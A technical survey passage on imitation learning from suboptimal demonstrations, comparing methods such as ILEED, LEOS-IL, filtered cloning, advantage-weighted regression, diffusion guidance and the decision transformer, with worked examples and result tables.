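| ILEED without situation lists | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| ILEED without names | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Full ILEED | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

ILEED needed both the names and the situation lists to beat the best specialist. When the specialists followed the program half the time outside their specialty, ILEED scored 0.86 and the best specialist scored 0.90. These demonstrators closely resemble the specialists in Proposition 4 of *Transcendence*, for whom the most likely action is always right. A clone that always took its most likely action might therefore have done well, but Beliaev and colleagues don't report that comparison.

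Their robot experiment used demonstrations from six people of differing ability, who had steered a robot arm to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average across seven combinations of these people, compared with 61.6% for a clone with a memory. Beliaev and colleagues don't give the people's own success rates, so this shows an advantage over cloning but not over the demonstrators.

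ILEED gained about 7 to 8 points when the operators were all of similar ability, 3 to 4 points when the data combined two ability groups, and nothing when it included everyone. This is also odd, because a method that works by telling good operators from bad ones should help most when the group is mixed. Chance may explain some of the pattern, since there were only three training runs per combination, but the gain may also come from something other than ranking people.

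For chess, the researchers used endgames with only kings and pawns, played by people rated between 1000 and 2000. They divided the players into five groups by rating and treated each group as one demonstrator, without telling the model which groups were stronger. ILEED ranked the groups correctly, with estimated expertise rising from 0.9207 for the weakest to 0.9329 for the strongest, though the top two differed by only 0.0001. But its policy played poorly, losing the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move by Stockfish's evaluation, compared with 4.00 for the clone and 12.30 for random moves. Much of that loss comes from a few moves that allowed an unavoidable checkmate, which the measure counts as 100 pawns.

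### Guessing who made each recording

A driver who takes the same detour every day doesn't fit ILEED's picture of random mistakes. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow for such habits with a method called LEOS-IL. They assume that all demonstrators mix the same good behavior with the same bad behavior, in different proportions. If $\alpha_i$ is the good share of demonstrator $i$'s recordings, the recorded pairs of situation and action have the distribution

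$$d_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\, d_{\text{good}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\, d_{\text{bad}}(s,a)$$

The bad behavior can be anything, including a consistent detour. The pairs are labeled with the demonstrator's name but not as good or bad, so LEOS-IL trains a model to predict who recorded each pair.

Suppose Ana's recordings are 90% good and Ben's are 10% good, and they recorded equal amounts. If a pair is good with probability $g$, the probability that Ana recorded it is

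$$0.9g + 0.1(1-g) = 0.1 + 0.8g$$

If the model gives Ana a probability of 0.82, then $g$ is 0.9. The good shares are unknown at the start, so the method begins with random guesses. It trains the model using these guesses, counts how many of each person's pairs now seem good, and updates the shares. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it alternates between the two estimates.

Guessing who made a recording reveals little about its quality when people are similarly skilled. If 15% of Ana's recordings are good and 5% of Ben's are, a good pair comes from Ana with probability 0.75 and a bad one with probability 0.47. The range between these probabilities is about a third as wide as before, so a small error in guessing the name causes a much larger error in $g$. If the two are equally skilled, the names carry no information about quality.

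Pan, Lu and colleagues saw this in simulations with six demonstrators. When the demonstrators' shares of good pairs ranged from 10% to 90%, the estimates were off by less than half a percentage point on average. When the shares ranged from 5% to 15%, the estimates for Ant, a task with a four-legged walker, ranged from 15% to 25%. The method still ranked the demonstrators correctly, but only about half of the pairs it classified as good actually were.

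Even with perfect guesses about names, the method can only sort the pairs into two groups, not identify which group is good. Swapping good and bad behavior would make Ana's recordings 10% good and Ben's 90%, but the same pairs would still come from the same people. An expert therefore has to judge at least one pair. The main experiments used five such judgments, but one worked about as well. ILEED doesn't need an expert because it assumes that bad behavior is random, so it treats any consistent behavior as good.

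In its next stage, LEOS-IL bases a reward on the estimated probability that an action is good, and improves a policy by reinforcement learning in the simulator. It also reclassifies the recorded pairs during this stage, which corrected most of the errors when the demonstrators had similar skills. ILEED and plain cloning do not run new trials in the simulator.

The tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The good behavior came from a fully trained program and the bad behavior from an early version of the same program. The table compares the imitators with the best demonstrator. That demonstrator's average return is the average of the two programs' returns, weighted by its shares of good and bad behavior.

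| Good shares | Task | Plain clone | ILEED | LEOS-IL | Best demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | Ant | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 6,216 |
| | HalfCheetah | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 14,756 |
| | Swimmer | 21 | 17 | 305 | 310 |
| | Walker2d | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 5,130 |
| 5% to 15% | Ant | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 2,091 |
| | HalfCheetah | 3,754 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 5,818 |
| | Swimmer | 28 | 34 | 195 | 86 |
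| | Walker2d | 437 | 605 | 2,962 | 1,317 |

LEOS-IL beats the clone and ILEED on every task. It beats the best demonstrator only when all the demonstrators are poor, because a demonstrator who is already 90% good leaves little room for improvement. It never beats the fully trained program, which scores 6,766 on Ant and 15,948 on HalfCheetah. The data contained that program's actions, so LEOS-IL recovered the best component of the data and didn't discover anything better.

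Part of LEOS-IL's lead over the offline methods depends on when those methods stop training. The table averages the last five saved versions of each policy. Using the true reward to pick the best version of ILEED on Swimmer would have given it a score of 345 in the first test, above LEOS-IL's 305. On Ant, choosing the version this way would have raised ILEED's score only to about 2,200.

LEOS-IL also keeps a fixed fraction of the recordings as good when it reclassifies them, and Pan, Lu and colleagues helped it by setting that fraction to the true average. On Ant with poor demonstrators, where 10% of the data was good, keeping 20% reduced the return from 5,932 to 1,757, while keeping 5% did almost no harm. A user who doesn't know the true fraction is therefore safer guessing low.

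The assumption that all demonstrators share the same bad behavior could cause errors with real people. Drivers have personal habits, such as keeping to the left of an aisle, that identify them but are unrelated to skill. A method that learns to judge quality by predicting who gave each demonstration might mistake these habits for skill. The experiments don't test this, because the simulated demonstrators differed only in how much of their behavior was good.

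Pan, Lu and colleagues also describe methods that rely on other assumptions or information. VILD (2020) infers each demonstrator's quality together with the reward, and assumes that demonstrators distort the same best actions to different degrees. L2D (2023) starts from a few quality labels. An earlier method, robust imitation learning, doesn't need labels but assumes that most of the data is good. In the test where half of the data was bad, it scored 102 on Ant, far below plain cloning.

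### When the data records skill

Chess websites rate their players, so a model can take each player's rating as an extra input during training. A user can then ask the trained model to play at a chosen rating. Zhang and colleagues did not give ChessFormer the ratings. Conditioning on a rating differs from conditioning on an episode's score because a rating describes the player, not how well a particular game went.

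Asking the model to play at a high rating removes the influence of weaker players, but doesn't by itself make it better than the strongest ones. By the argument behind Proposition 1, a perfect copy of players rated 2500 makes decisions as good as theirs on average. To do better, the model has to either remove their errors, for example by choosing the move they are most likely to play, or extrapolate to a rating above theirs.

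Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, examined what the rating input changes inside Maia-2, a single model that covers all the skill levels of the original Maia's separate networks. The researchers chose positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones, so some rise in accuracy with rating was inevitable. It found the best move 14% of the time when the rating was set below 1200 and 89% of the time when it was set to 1800 to 1999. More surprisingly, simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the model's internal state with about 96% accuracy at every rating.

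Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a move, to choose the best move. Accuracy for the lowest ratings rose to 83%. A low rating therefore seems to change how the model uses its knowledge more than what it represents, so a model of average players may contain the information needed to play better than it does. But the retraining used positions where Maia-2 already found the best move at its highest rating, so it doesn't show that the model can exceed that level.

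Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, tested a similar model, Allie, in games against people. They trained it on 91 million fast games from Lichess. The rating input is a blend of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000:

$$v_k = \gamma\, v_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, v_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

A request for $k = 2500$ is therefore one-fifth weak and four-fifths strong. When Allie got this request and always played its most likely move, it performed at about 2260 against opponents rated around 2500, 240 points below the players it was supposed to imitate. It reached 2528 only when it also searched through possible continuations, searching more where a person would think for longer.

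The search used Allie's predictions of who would win, which Allie had learned from the results of human games. The gain therefore didn't require a stronger teacher, but it did need the rules of chess and extra computation during play. Like the strongest version of Maia, Allie without search seems to lack the ability to calculate moves ahead, and a recorded rating can't supply it.

DeepMind's StarCraft models show a similar shortfall. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) trained a clone with each player's rating as an input, then set that input to its highest value during play. The paper still describes the result as "a smoothed version of all the policies that generated the dataset." The clone won 88% of its games against a built-in opponent, and further training on games won by players rated above 6,200 raised this to 95%. That training should have helped much less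 if the highest rating setting had already reproduced the best players' behavior.

A user can also ask for a rating higher than any in the data. *Amadeus* (2026) describes a chess model that accepts ratings up to 5000, far above any human player's. Like Allie, it blends two learned vectors, so every number in the range produces a valid input. But no recorded game shows how a player rated 4000 would move. The model can only extrapolate from the differences it learned between weaker and stronger players, and training doesn't test whether this still produces better moves at such high ratings.

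## Imitating only the better behavior: filtering and advantage weighting

A player's rating reflects both good and bad games. If each recorded run has its own return, a learner can instead discard the runs with low returns, regardless of who produced them.

### Keeping the best episodes

Filtered cloning ranks the episodes by return and clones only the top share. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, call it top-% behavior cloning. It first served as a baseline for the decision transformer, a model that takes the desired return as an input.

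Suppose a driver passes 20 junctions per run, turns correctly at each with probability ½, and earns a point for each correct turn. The driver averages 10 points. A filter that keeps only runs with at least 14 correct turns keeps just under 6% of them. These runs average 14.5 points, so a clone trained on them also averages 14.5. The clone beats its only demonstrator, but it still turns the wrong way at more than a quarter of the junctions, because the kept runs contain wrong turns too. The filter also discards 92% of the driver's correct turns, because they happened in runs with fewer than 14.

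A stricter filter would help only with far more data, because only about one run in a million has no wrong turns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that for filtering to compete with the best policy, the fraction of runs kept may have to shrink exponentially as the task gets longer.

The best episodes may also be the easiest or luckiest ones. In the warehouse, the runs with the highest returns mostly began near the dock, so a clone of them has few examples to learn from of how to reach the dock from far away. Luck during the run is a bigger problem. Suppose half of the runs take the usual route and score 85. The other half try a gate that is open one time in ten, and score 95 if it is open and 50 if it is closed. The top 5% of runs all went through the open gate, so a clone of those runs always tries the gate. It averages 54.5, while the full set of recordings averaged almost 70.

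*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) compared filtered and plain cloning on standard simulated tasks. The filter kept every successful run in the mazes and the top tenth of runs elsewhere. A score of 0 matches random behavior, and 100 matches an expert.

| Recordings | Plain clone | Filtered clone |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, one expert program and one mediocre one | 71.7 | 104.3 |
| Walking, a program's attempts while it was learning | 26.9 | 59.7 |
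| Walking, one mediocre program | 56.9 | 58.1 |
| Walking, random movements | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Mazes | 16.7 | 41.4 |
| Kitchen, some people do all the tasks in order | 38.0 | 66.0 |
| Kitchen, nobody does all the tasks in order | 51.5 | 40.0 |
| Kitchen, everyone does all the tasks in order | 65.0 | 4.0 |

Filtering helps when the data contains clearly better and worse episodes. When one mediocre program made all the recordings, the episodes differed little in quality. Performance probably collapsed in the last row because the filter discarded nine-tenths of a small set of human demonstrations that were all good.

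### From episodes to actions

A learner that can judge single actions doesn't have to discard a whole run because of one mistake. It could keep every correct turn the driver made at the 20 junctions, including those from the worst runs, and a clone trained on those turns would score 20.

The usual measure is the advantage. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the average return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the old policy from then on, and $V(s)$ for the average return when the old policy picks this action too. The advantage is the difference:

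$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Now look for a new policy $\pi$ with a high expected advantage that stays close to the old policy $\mu$, which here is the average behavior in the recordings. In a single situation, this means maximizing

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,A(a) \;-\; L \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. $L$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Most papers call it $\beta$, as in Li and Liu's formula for language models.) At the best $\pi$, moving a tiny bit of probability from one action to another can't change the total. This requires $A(a) - L\log(\pi(a)/\mu(a))$ to be the same for every action, which gives

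$$\pi(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mu(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(a)}{L}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the demonstrators take action a 70% of the time and action b 30% of the time, and the actions are worth 1 and 2. The average value is 1.3, so the advantages are −0.3 and 0.7. With $L = 0.5$, the share of b becomes

$$\frac{0.3\,e^{1.4}}{0.7\,e^{-0.6} + 0.3\,e^{1.4}} = \frac{1.22}{1.60} \approx 76\%$$

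and the expected value rises from 1.3 to 1.76. Always taking b would be worth 2, but the penalty for moving that far from the data would outweigh most of the gain. A weaker penalty of $L = 0.25$ raises the share of b to 96%, and a stronger one of $L = 2$ raises it only to 41%.

The learner doesn't need to know $\mu$ to find this policy. It can run ordinary behavioral cloning with a weight on each recorded action:

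$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{L}\right)\log \pi(a|s)\right]$$

In the example, each recording of a counts as 0.55 recordings and each recording of b as 4.06. Actions that nobody took still get no weight, so an exact solution only redistributes probability among the actions in the data.

Showing the better examples to the network more often has the same average effect. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a robot clothes-folding contest, picks each recorded moment with a probability proportional to $e^A$, with $A$ kept between −2 and 2. The best moments therefore come up about 55 times as often as the worst. This saves computation because the program rarely has to load the images for poor moments.

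### Estimating the advantage

Demonstration data doesn't include advantages, so every method in this family has to estimate them. The methods differ in how they estimate advantages and how they turn the estimates into weights.

MARWIL (2018) is an early member of the family. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) describes MARWIL's objective as cloning weighted by $\exp(A)$, which is the formula above with $L = 1$.

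*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derives the weights much as above, from the expected improvement over the old policy. Its method, AWR, fits a model of $V(s)$ to the recorded returns and estimates an action's advantage as the return that followed minus $V(s)$. AWR can work from fixed recordings, but Peng and colleagues mainly use it in repeated rounds, each with new data from the latest policy.

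They found that subtracting $V(s)$ was crucial. Within any one situation, it doesn't change the relative weights of the actions, since it multiplies them all by the same factor. But it does change how much each situation counts. Runs that pass a square near the dock might go on to earn 95 points, and runs that pass a distant one 80. Without the subtraction, and with $L = 3$, each recording from the near square would count about 150 times as much as one from the distant square, and a network with limited capacity would learn little about the distant squares.

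If the return of a single run is used as the estimate, luck can again make a bad choice look good. Going for the gate is worth 54.5 on average, so its true advantage is about −15, but a run that finds the gate open appears to have an advantage of +25. With $L = 10$, the weighted clone tries the gate 23% of the time and does better than the recordings. With $L = 3$, the few lucky runs get such large weights that the clone tries the gate 74% of the time and averages 62.5, worse than the recordings. To reduce this noise, Peng and colleagues combine the observed rewards with the value model's estimates for later situations, which gave somewhat better results than plain returns.

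Estimating the value of later situations also lets a learner combine parts of different runs, which is called stitching. Suppose two drivers go from the same start through the same doorway to the dock. One takes 5 moves to reach the doorway and 25 more to reach the dock, and the other takes 25 and then 5. Both score 70, so their returns don't show which first half was better. But if the learner values the doorway at 95, the return from there in the run with the faster second half, the fast first half is worth 90 and the slow one 70. A clone that favors both fast halves can reach the dock in 10 moves and score 90, which is 20 points more than either driver.

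Implicit Q-learning estimates values in this way. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) gives the two steps. The method fits $Q(s,a)$ to the observed reward plus the value of the next situation, and fits $V(s)$ with a lopsided squared error:

$$|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\;u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if the action is worse than $V(s)$ and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$, all errors count equally, and $V(s)$ is the average value of the recorded actions. At $\tau = 0.9$, actions better than $V(s)$ count nine times as much as worse ones, which raises $V(s)$ from 1.3 to 1.79 in the example with actions a and b. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best recorded action. The method never estimates the value of an action that isn't in the data.

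Critic regularized regression (CRR) also learns $Q$, with a model called the critic. In the version that Zhou and Levine test, it clones only actions with a positive advantage and gives them all equal weight, so it would keep only action b in the example. The drawback is that an action barely above average counts as much as an excellent one. A strict filter can also discard every recording from a situation. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that this may happen with a related method called BAIL if it overestimates what is achievable in that situation.

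### When weighting must help

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, one round of weighting can't lower the expected return. The weight can be any bounded, non-negative function of the advantage that never falls as the advantage rises. Capped exponential weights and CRR's filter both qualify.

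The proof starts with a single decision. In each situation, better actions get at least as much weight as worse ones, so the weighted average of $Q$ is at least the plain average, $V$. Using the new policy for one decision and the old one afterwards therefore can't lower the expected return. Repeating this argument for each later decision shows that using the new policy throughout can't lower it either.

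The theorem compares the clone with the average behavior in the data, so it doesn't guarantee that the clone beats the best demonstrator. For the three warehouse drivers who average 40, 60 and 80, it guarantees only 60. In the example with actions a and b, if ten demonstrators each take b 30% of the time, they all average 1.3, and the weighted clone beats all of them with 1.76. If instead three of them always take b and the other seven never do, the recordings look the same and the clone still averages 1.76, but the best demonstrators score 2. Weighting is most likely to beat the best demonstrator when everyone makes some mistakes, or when different people are better in different places.

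The theorem also assumes that the learner uses the true advantages and that the fit is exact. Suppose b is worth 0.5, but the learner estimates it at 2. With $L = 0.5$, the share of b still rises to 76%, and the expected value falls from 0.85 to 0.62. Such errors are likely when the data contains many actions with only a few recordings each. Some of these actions will by chance look better than they are, and these get large weights. Peng and colleagues cap the weights because very large ones can make training unstable, and the cap also limits the effect of any one such error.

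Zhou and Levine found signs of this problem in simulated tasks where a robot moves a cube. A small critic worked better than a commonly used larger one for nearly all of the four methods they tried, and they suggest the larger one overfits the recordings.

Data quality also matters. Kumar, Hong and colleagues concluded in 2022 that offline reinforcement learning can outperform cloning when the data is noisy or rewards are sparse, and that on long tasks, offline reinforcement learning on noisy data can even beat cloning an expert. Near-perfect demonstrations leave less room for improvement and contain few mistakes from which a critic could learn what to avoid.

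### Guiding a diffusion policy

Many recent robot policies are diffusion policies, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an action. Weighted training can work poorly for them because a few examples with large weights dominate each update. It also requires a new training run for every value of $L$ a developer wants to try.

Frans and colleagues avoid both problems with a method called CFGRL. They train one network to remove noise in two ways, either toward recorded actions in general or toward recorded actions with an advantage of at least zero. During use, they combine the two directions:

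$$v = v_{\text{all}} + w\,(v_{\text{good}} - v_{\text{all}})$$

With $w = 0$ the policy is a plain clone, and with $w = 1$ it is a clone of the better actions. Larger values exaggerate the difference between these two policies, and the developer can change $w$ without retraining. In theory, all values above zero should give the same policy, because the label gives good actions a weight of 1 and bad ones a weight of 0, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged. In practice, raising $w$ often improved the results up to a point, beyond which the policy probably strayed too far from the data.

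Frans and colleagues tested this on robomimic, a 2021 collection of human demonstrations for simulated robot arms. One part comes from skilled operators and another from people of mixed ability. The table shows success rates:

| Task | AWR, skilled | CFGRL, skilled | AWR, mixed | CFGRL, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 100% | 80% | 98% |
| Move a can | 96% | 99% | 64% | 78% |
| Put a square nut on a rod | 16% | 50% | 3% | 17% |
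| Pass an object between two arms | 6% | 7% | 0% | 2% |

Guidance did at least as well as AWR in every case, and both used the same value estimates. But neither method made mixed data as useful as skilled data, and the results for the nut task were poor. Beliaev and colleagues' clone with a memory succeeded 61.6% of the time on that task when trained on data from the same mixed-ability group. The comparison is rough because the networks and data selection differ, but it suggests that choosing a suitable network for cloning can matter more than weighting the actions.

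The direction of the push can also come from a separate classifier. *PPGuide* (2026) steers a diffusion policy toward actions that its classifier links to success and away from those it links to failure. The actions that matter for success, such as the final grasp, make up only a small part of an episode, and a constant pull toward them can disrupt everything else. The method corrects only some of the noise-removal steps, such as every second one. This worked almost as well as correcting every step and took less computation.

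### Pushing toward higher advantages

CFGRL's label shows only whether an action is at least average, not how good it is. Zhou and Levine instead give the policy the advantage itself as an input. Simply requesting a high advantage has two problems. The policy is supposed to produce actions near the requested level, so it avoids even better ones. In practice, the requested advantage also tends to have little effect. In a simple version, changing it altered the actions less than half as much as changing the random noise did.

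To solve the first problem, their method, Advantage Guidance, uses the difference between a high request $y_+$ and a low one $y_-$. They treat each request as the true advantage plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The log-probability of a request $y$ is then $-(y-A)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\frac{(y_- - A)^2 - (y_+ - A)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{y_+ - y_-}{\sigma^2}\,A + \text{constant}$$

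The squares of $A$ cancel, so a higher advantage is always better. Pushing in this direction with strength $w$ has the same target as exponential weighting with $L = \sigma^2 / (w(y_+ - y_-))$.

The policy learns to respond to requests by training on seven extra actions for every recorded one. A plain behavioral clone generates the extra actions, and the critic estimates their advantages. The policy can then learn to tell good actions from bad ones in the same situation, but it depends on the critic's estimates for the unrecorded actions.

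All the methods in the next table used the same critic. Unlike the others, EDP trains the policy to maximize the critic's estimates directly while keeping it near the data. The recordings for the first three tasks came from programs pursuing random goals, and those for the last two came from near-expert demonstrators.

| Task | CRR | AWR | CFGRL | EDP | Advantage Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
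| One cube | 76% | 88% | 85% | 99% | 95% |
| Scene with several objects | 90% | 85% | 93% | 74% | 86% |
| Button puzzle | 2% | 2% | 2% | 64% | 79% |
| Two blocks | 55% | 35% | 77% | 84% | 91% |
| Chamber | 49% | 40% | 62% | 55% | 73% |

On the puzzle, the three methods that train the policy only on recorded actions almost always failed, although the critic contained enough information for a success rate of 79%. These methods failed to turn good estimates into a good policy. But on the scene task, CRR's simple filter did better than Advantage Guidance, and on a task with two cubes, every method succeeded less than 8% of the time.

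The table compares the methods with each other, not with the demonstrators. On the last two tasks, the demonstrators already had high success rates, so we can't conclude from scores of 91% and 73% that the policy outperformed them.

### Critiques instead of scores

An advantage measures how good an action was, but not what was wrong with it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use short written comments instead. A program uses features such as the distance to an object and the state of the robot's gripper to write how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. A small language model learns from expert, mediocre and random recordings to predict these comments given the situation and action.

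The policy then clones the expert recordings with an extra loss:

$$\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(c\,|\,s, a_{\text{expert}}) - \log p(c\,|\,s, a_{\text{policy}})\big]\,\Big]_+$$

where $c$ is the comment on the expert's action and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. If the comment is "the arm is moving toward the block" and the policy moves the arm away, the language model gives the comment a lower probability and the loss rises.

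When a robot had to push two blocks to their targets, the comments raised a plain clone's success rate from 34.4% to 47.2%. On putting a lid on a box, the clone's rate rose from 54.8% to 80.4%, though an older method that weights recordings by how expert-like they are reached 82.0%. On inserting a peg, which requires great precision, the clone's rate rose by less than a percentage point.

It is less clear that the gain depends on language. When Yang and colleagues reduced the comments to a single reward, success fell to 38.8% with the blocks and 63.6% with the lid. When they replaced the text with categories for the same three kinds of feedback, success was 40.4% with the blocks and 82.0% with the lid. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having several kinds of feedback, and the wording itself seems to help on some tasks but not others.

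The method can also work without a separate set of expert recordings. Yang and colleagues selected stretches where several actions in a row had positive comments, and treated these as expert data. In the lid task, where only a third of the selected data came from experts, the clone with comments succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 50.0% for a plain clone. In a sweeping task where 84% of the selected data came from experts, the comments lowered success from 94.7% to 88.0%.

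The extra loss is zero once the comments fit the policy's actions as well as they fit the expert's, so the method trains the policy to match the expert, not surpass them. It also requires someone who understands each task well enough to write the program that comments on it. When Yang and colleagues used a general-purpose model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to write the comments for the lid task, its comments on how the movement should change matched their program's only 18.8% of the time. The clone's success rate fell to 55.2%, about the same as with no comments.

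## Asking for a high score: return-conditioned imitation

Return-conditioned imitation learns from all the recordings, good and bad, whereas filtering and weighting improve a clone by giving poor behavior little or no influence. The model learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation and the return that followed. A user then asks for the action that goes with a high return. Chess models that take a rating as an input work similarly.

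A bad run is a perfectly good demonstration of how to get a bad score. If a warehouse driver wanders for 60 moves and scores 40, the recording shows what to do when someone asks for 40. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, describe such runs as optimal training data for matching their own return, though not for maximizing it. With $g$ for the return, training looks for

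$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,g)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a|s,g)\right]$$

which is behavioral cloning with one extra input.

### Rewards as commands

Many reinforcement learning methods predict the reward that will follow an action. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) instead proposed giving the model a command, such as to earn a certain reward within a certain time, and having it output an action. Any stretch of recorded behavior can serve as a training example, because the reward it earned and the time it took define a command that it fulfilled. A single run of 1,000 steps contains about half a million stretches. A stretch that earned 10 points also shows how to earn more than 5, so Schmidhuber suggested training on "more than" commands as well.

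*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) uses a small task to show how the right action depends on the requested score and number of steps. At the start, action A earns 2 points and leads to a place where the only available action loses 1. Action B earns 1 point and ends the run. An agent asked for 2 points in one step should choose A, but if asked for 1 point in one step, it should choose B. If asked for 1 point in two steps, it should choose A, because 2 − 1 = 1.

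For larger tasks, a neural network learned in repeated rounds, starting with random behavior. In each round it trained on the best runs so far, and was then asked for a return equal to or slightly above the average of the very best ones. On a lunar-lander game, the returns a trained network achieved correlated with the returns requested at about 0.98. The method beat two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on a game called TakeCover, but took much longer than competing algorithms to learn to balance a double pendulum.

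Kumar and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method and also tested it on fixed recordings. When all the recordings came from one half-trained program, the return-conditioned model did about as well as a plain clone. A version that used the advantage instead of the return did better than the program's average. Both teams found that a network makes poor use of the request when it is only another input alongside the situation, so they had the request multiply signals inside the network to strengthen its effect.

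### The decision transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed recordings with GPT, a network design made for language. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a recorded episode to a sentence and the desired return to a prompt. An episode of $T$ steps becomes a sequence with three entries per step, the remaining return, the situation and the action:

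$$(\hat R_t, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{with} \quad \hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

At each step the model reads the last $K$ steps of this sequence, up to the current situation, and predicts the action. When actions come from a list, the training loss is

$$-\log \pi(a_t \,|\, \hat R_{t-K+1}, s_{t-K+1}, a_{t-K+1}, \dots, \hat R_t, s_t)$$

averaged over the steps. For continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, the loss is the squared distance to the recorded action. Chen and colleagues also tried having the model predict situations and returns, but this didn't improve its performance.

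Recordings supply $\hat R_t$ during training, but when the model acts, someone has to choose the first value. After each action, the program subtracts the reward received:

$$\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - r_t$$

Suppose the cart starts ten squares from the dock and the user requests 90 points. The first move loses a point, so the remaining request rises to 91. After nine good moves, the request is 99, which is what the last move earns.

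### What a request does to the policy

Bayes' rule shows which policy the model should learn, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain in their analysis of return conditioning. Write $\beta(a|s)$ for the demonstrators' average policy. In situation $s$, the probability that the demonstrators take action $a$ and go on to get return $g$ is $\beta(a|s)\,P(g|s,a)$. It is also $P(g|s)\,P(a|s,g)$. Setting the two equal gives

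$$P(a|s,g) = \beta(a|s)\,\frac{P(g|s,a)}{P(g|s)}$$

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the model's probability of taking an action is the demonstrators' probability multiplied by how often that action led to the requested return, relative to the average for that situation. An action that no demonstrator took still has a probability of zero.

Suppose that at some junction the demonstrators go east 20% of the time and earn 10 points, and go north the rest of the time and earn 5. Nothing else affects the return. A request for 10 points gives

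$$P(\text{east}|10) = 0.2 \times \frac{1}{0.2} = 1, \qquad P(\text{north}|10) = 0.8 \times \frac{0}{0.2} = 0$$

The imitator always goes east and earns 10, while the demonstrators average 6. A clone that always takes the most likely action would go north and earn 5. Using the recorded returns lets the imitator avoid a common mistake that a lower temperature would make more frequent. As with weighting, the imitator beats every demonstrator only if they all make some mistakes.

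In longer tasks the request also has to guide later decisions. The driver from the previous section has an even chance of turning correctly at each of 20 junctions, and earns a point for each correct turn. With $k$ points still requested and $n$ junctions left, the formula gives a correct turn a probability of $k/n$. An imitator asked for 14 points therefore makes the first turn correctly 70% of the time. Each point it earns reduces the remaining request by one, so it finishes with exactly 14. If asked for 20, it makes every turn correctly.

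Only about one run in a million earns 20 points, so in practice the network has to learn from other runs how to start when asked for that score. The ends of runs help, because one run in 32 gets its last five turns right, whatever happened earlier. Filtering runs by total return would discard many of these.

A return-conditioned model resembles a clone trained on filtered data, with a separate filter for each situation. If the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful episode, conditioning on success and cloning only the successful episodes should give the same policy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes this policy as a cautious improvement that can change too little when actions have a small effect on success. For example, if demonstrators choose equally often an action that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time, conditioning on success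 raises the better action's share only from 50% to about 55%.

### The original results

The clearest case in Chen and colleagues' paper of a learner outperforming its demonstrators is a small grid game called Key-to-Door. The player starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and reaches a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the player picked up the key. All the recordings came from a program that moved at random. Chen and colleagues compared the decision transformer with a clone trained on the successful episodes and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline reinforcement learning method that lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data.

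| Recordings | Random program | Plain clone | CQL | Clone of successes | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 13.1% | 69.9% | 71.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 13.3% | 95.1% | 94.6% |

The decision transformer and the clone trained only on successful episodes perform almost equally well, as the formula predicts for a task with a single reward for success. CQL has to pass the value of the final reward back step by step, through the empty room, to when the player picks up the key.

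The Atari training data was 1% of the recordings of a DQN program learning each game. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional player. The filtered clone's score is the best of three versions, trained on the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the data.

| Game | Plain clone | Filtered clone | CQL | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 138.9 | 108.2 | 211.1 | 267.5 |
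| Q\*bert | 17.3 | 16.0 | 104.2 | 15.4 |
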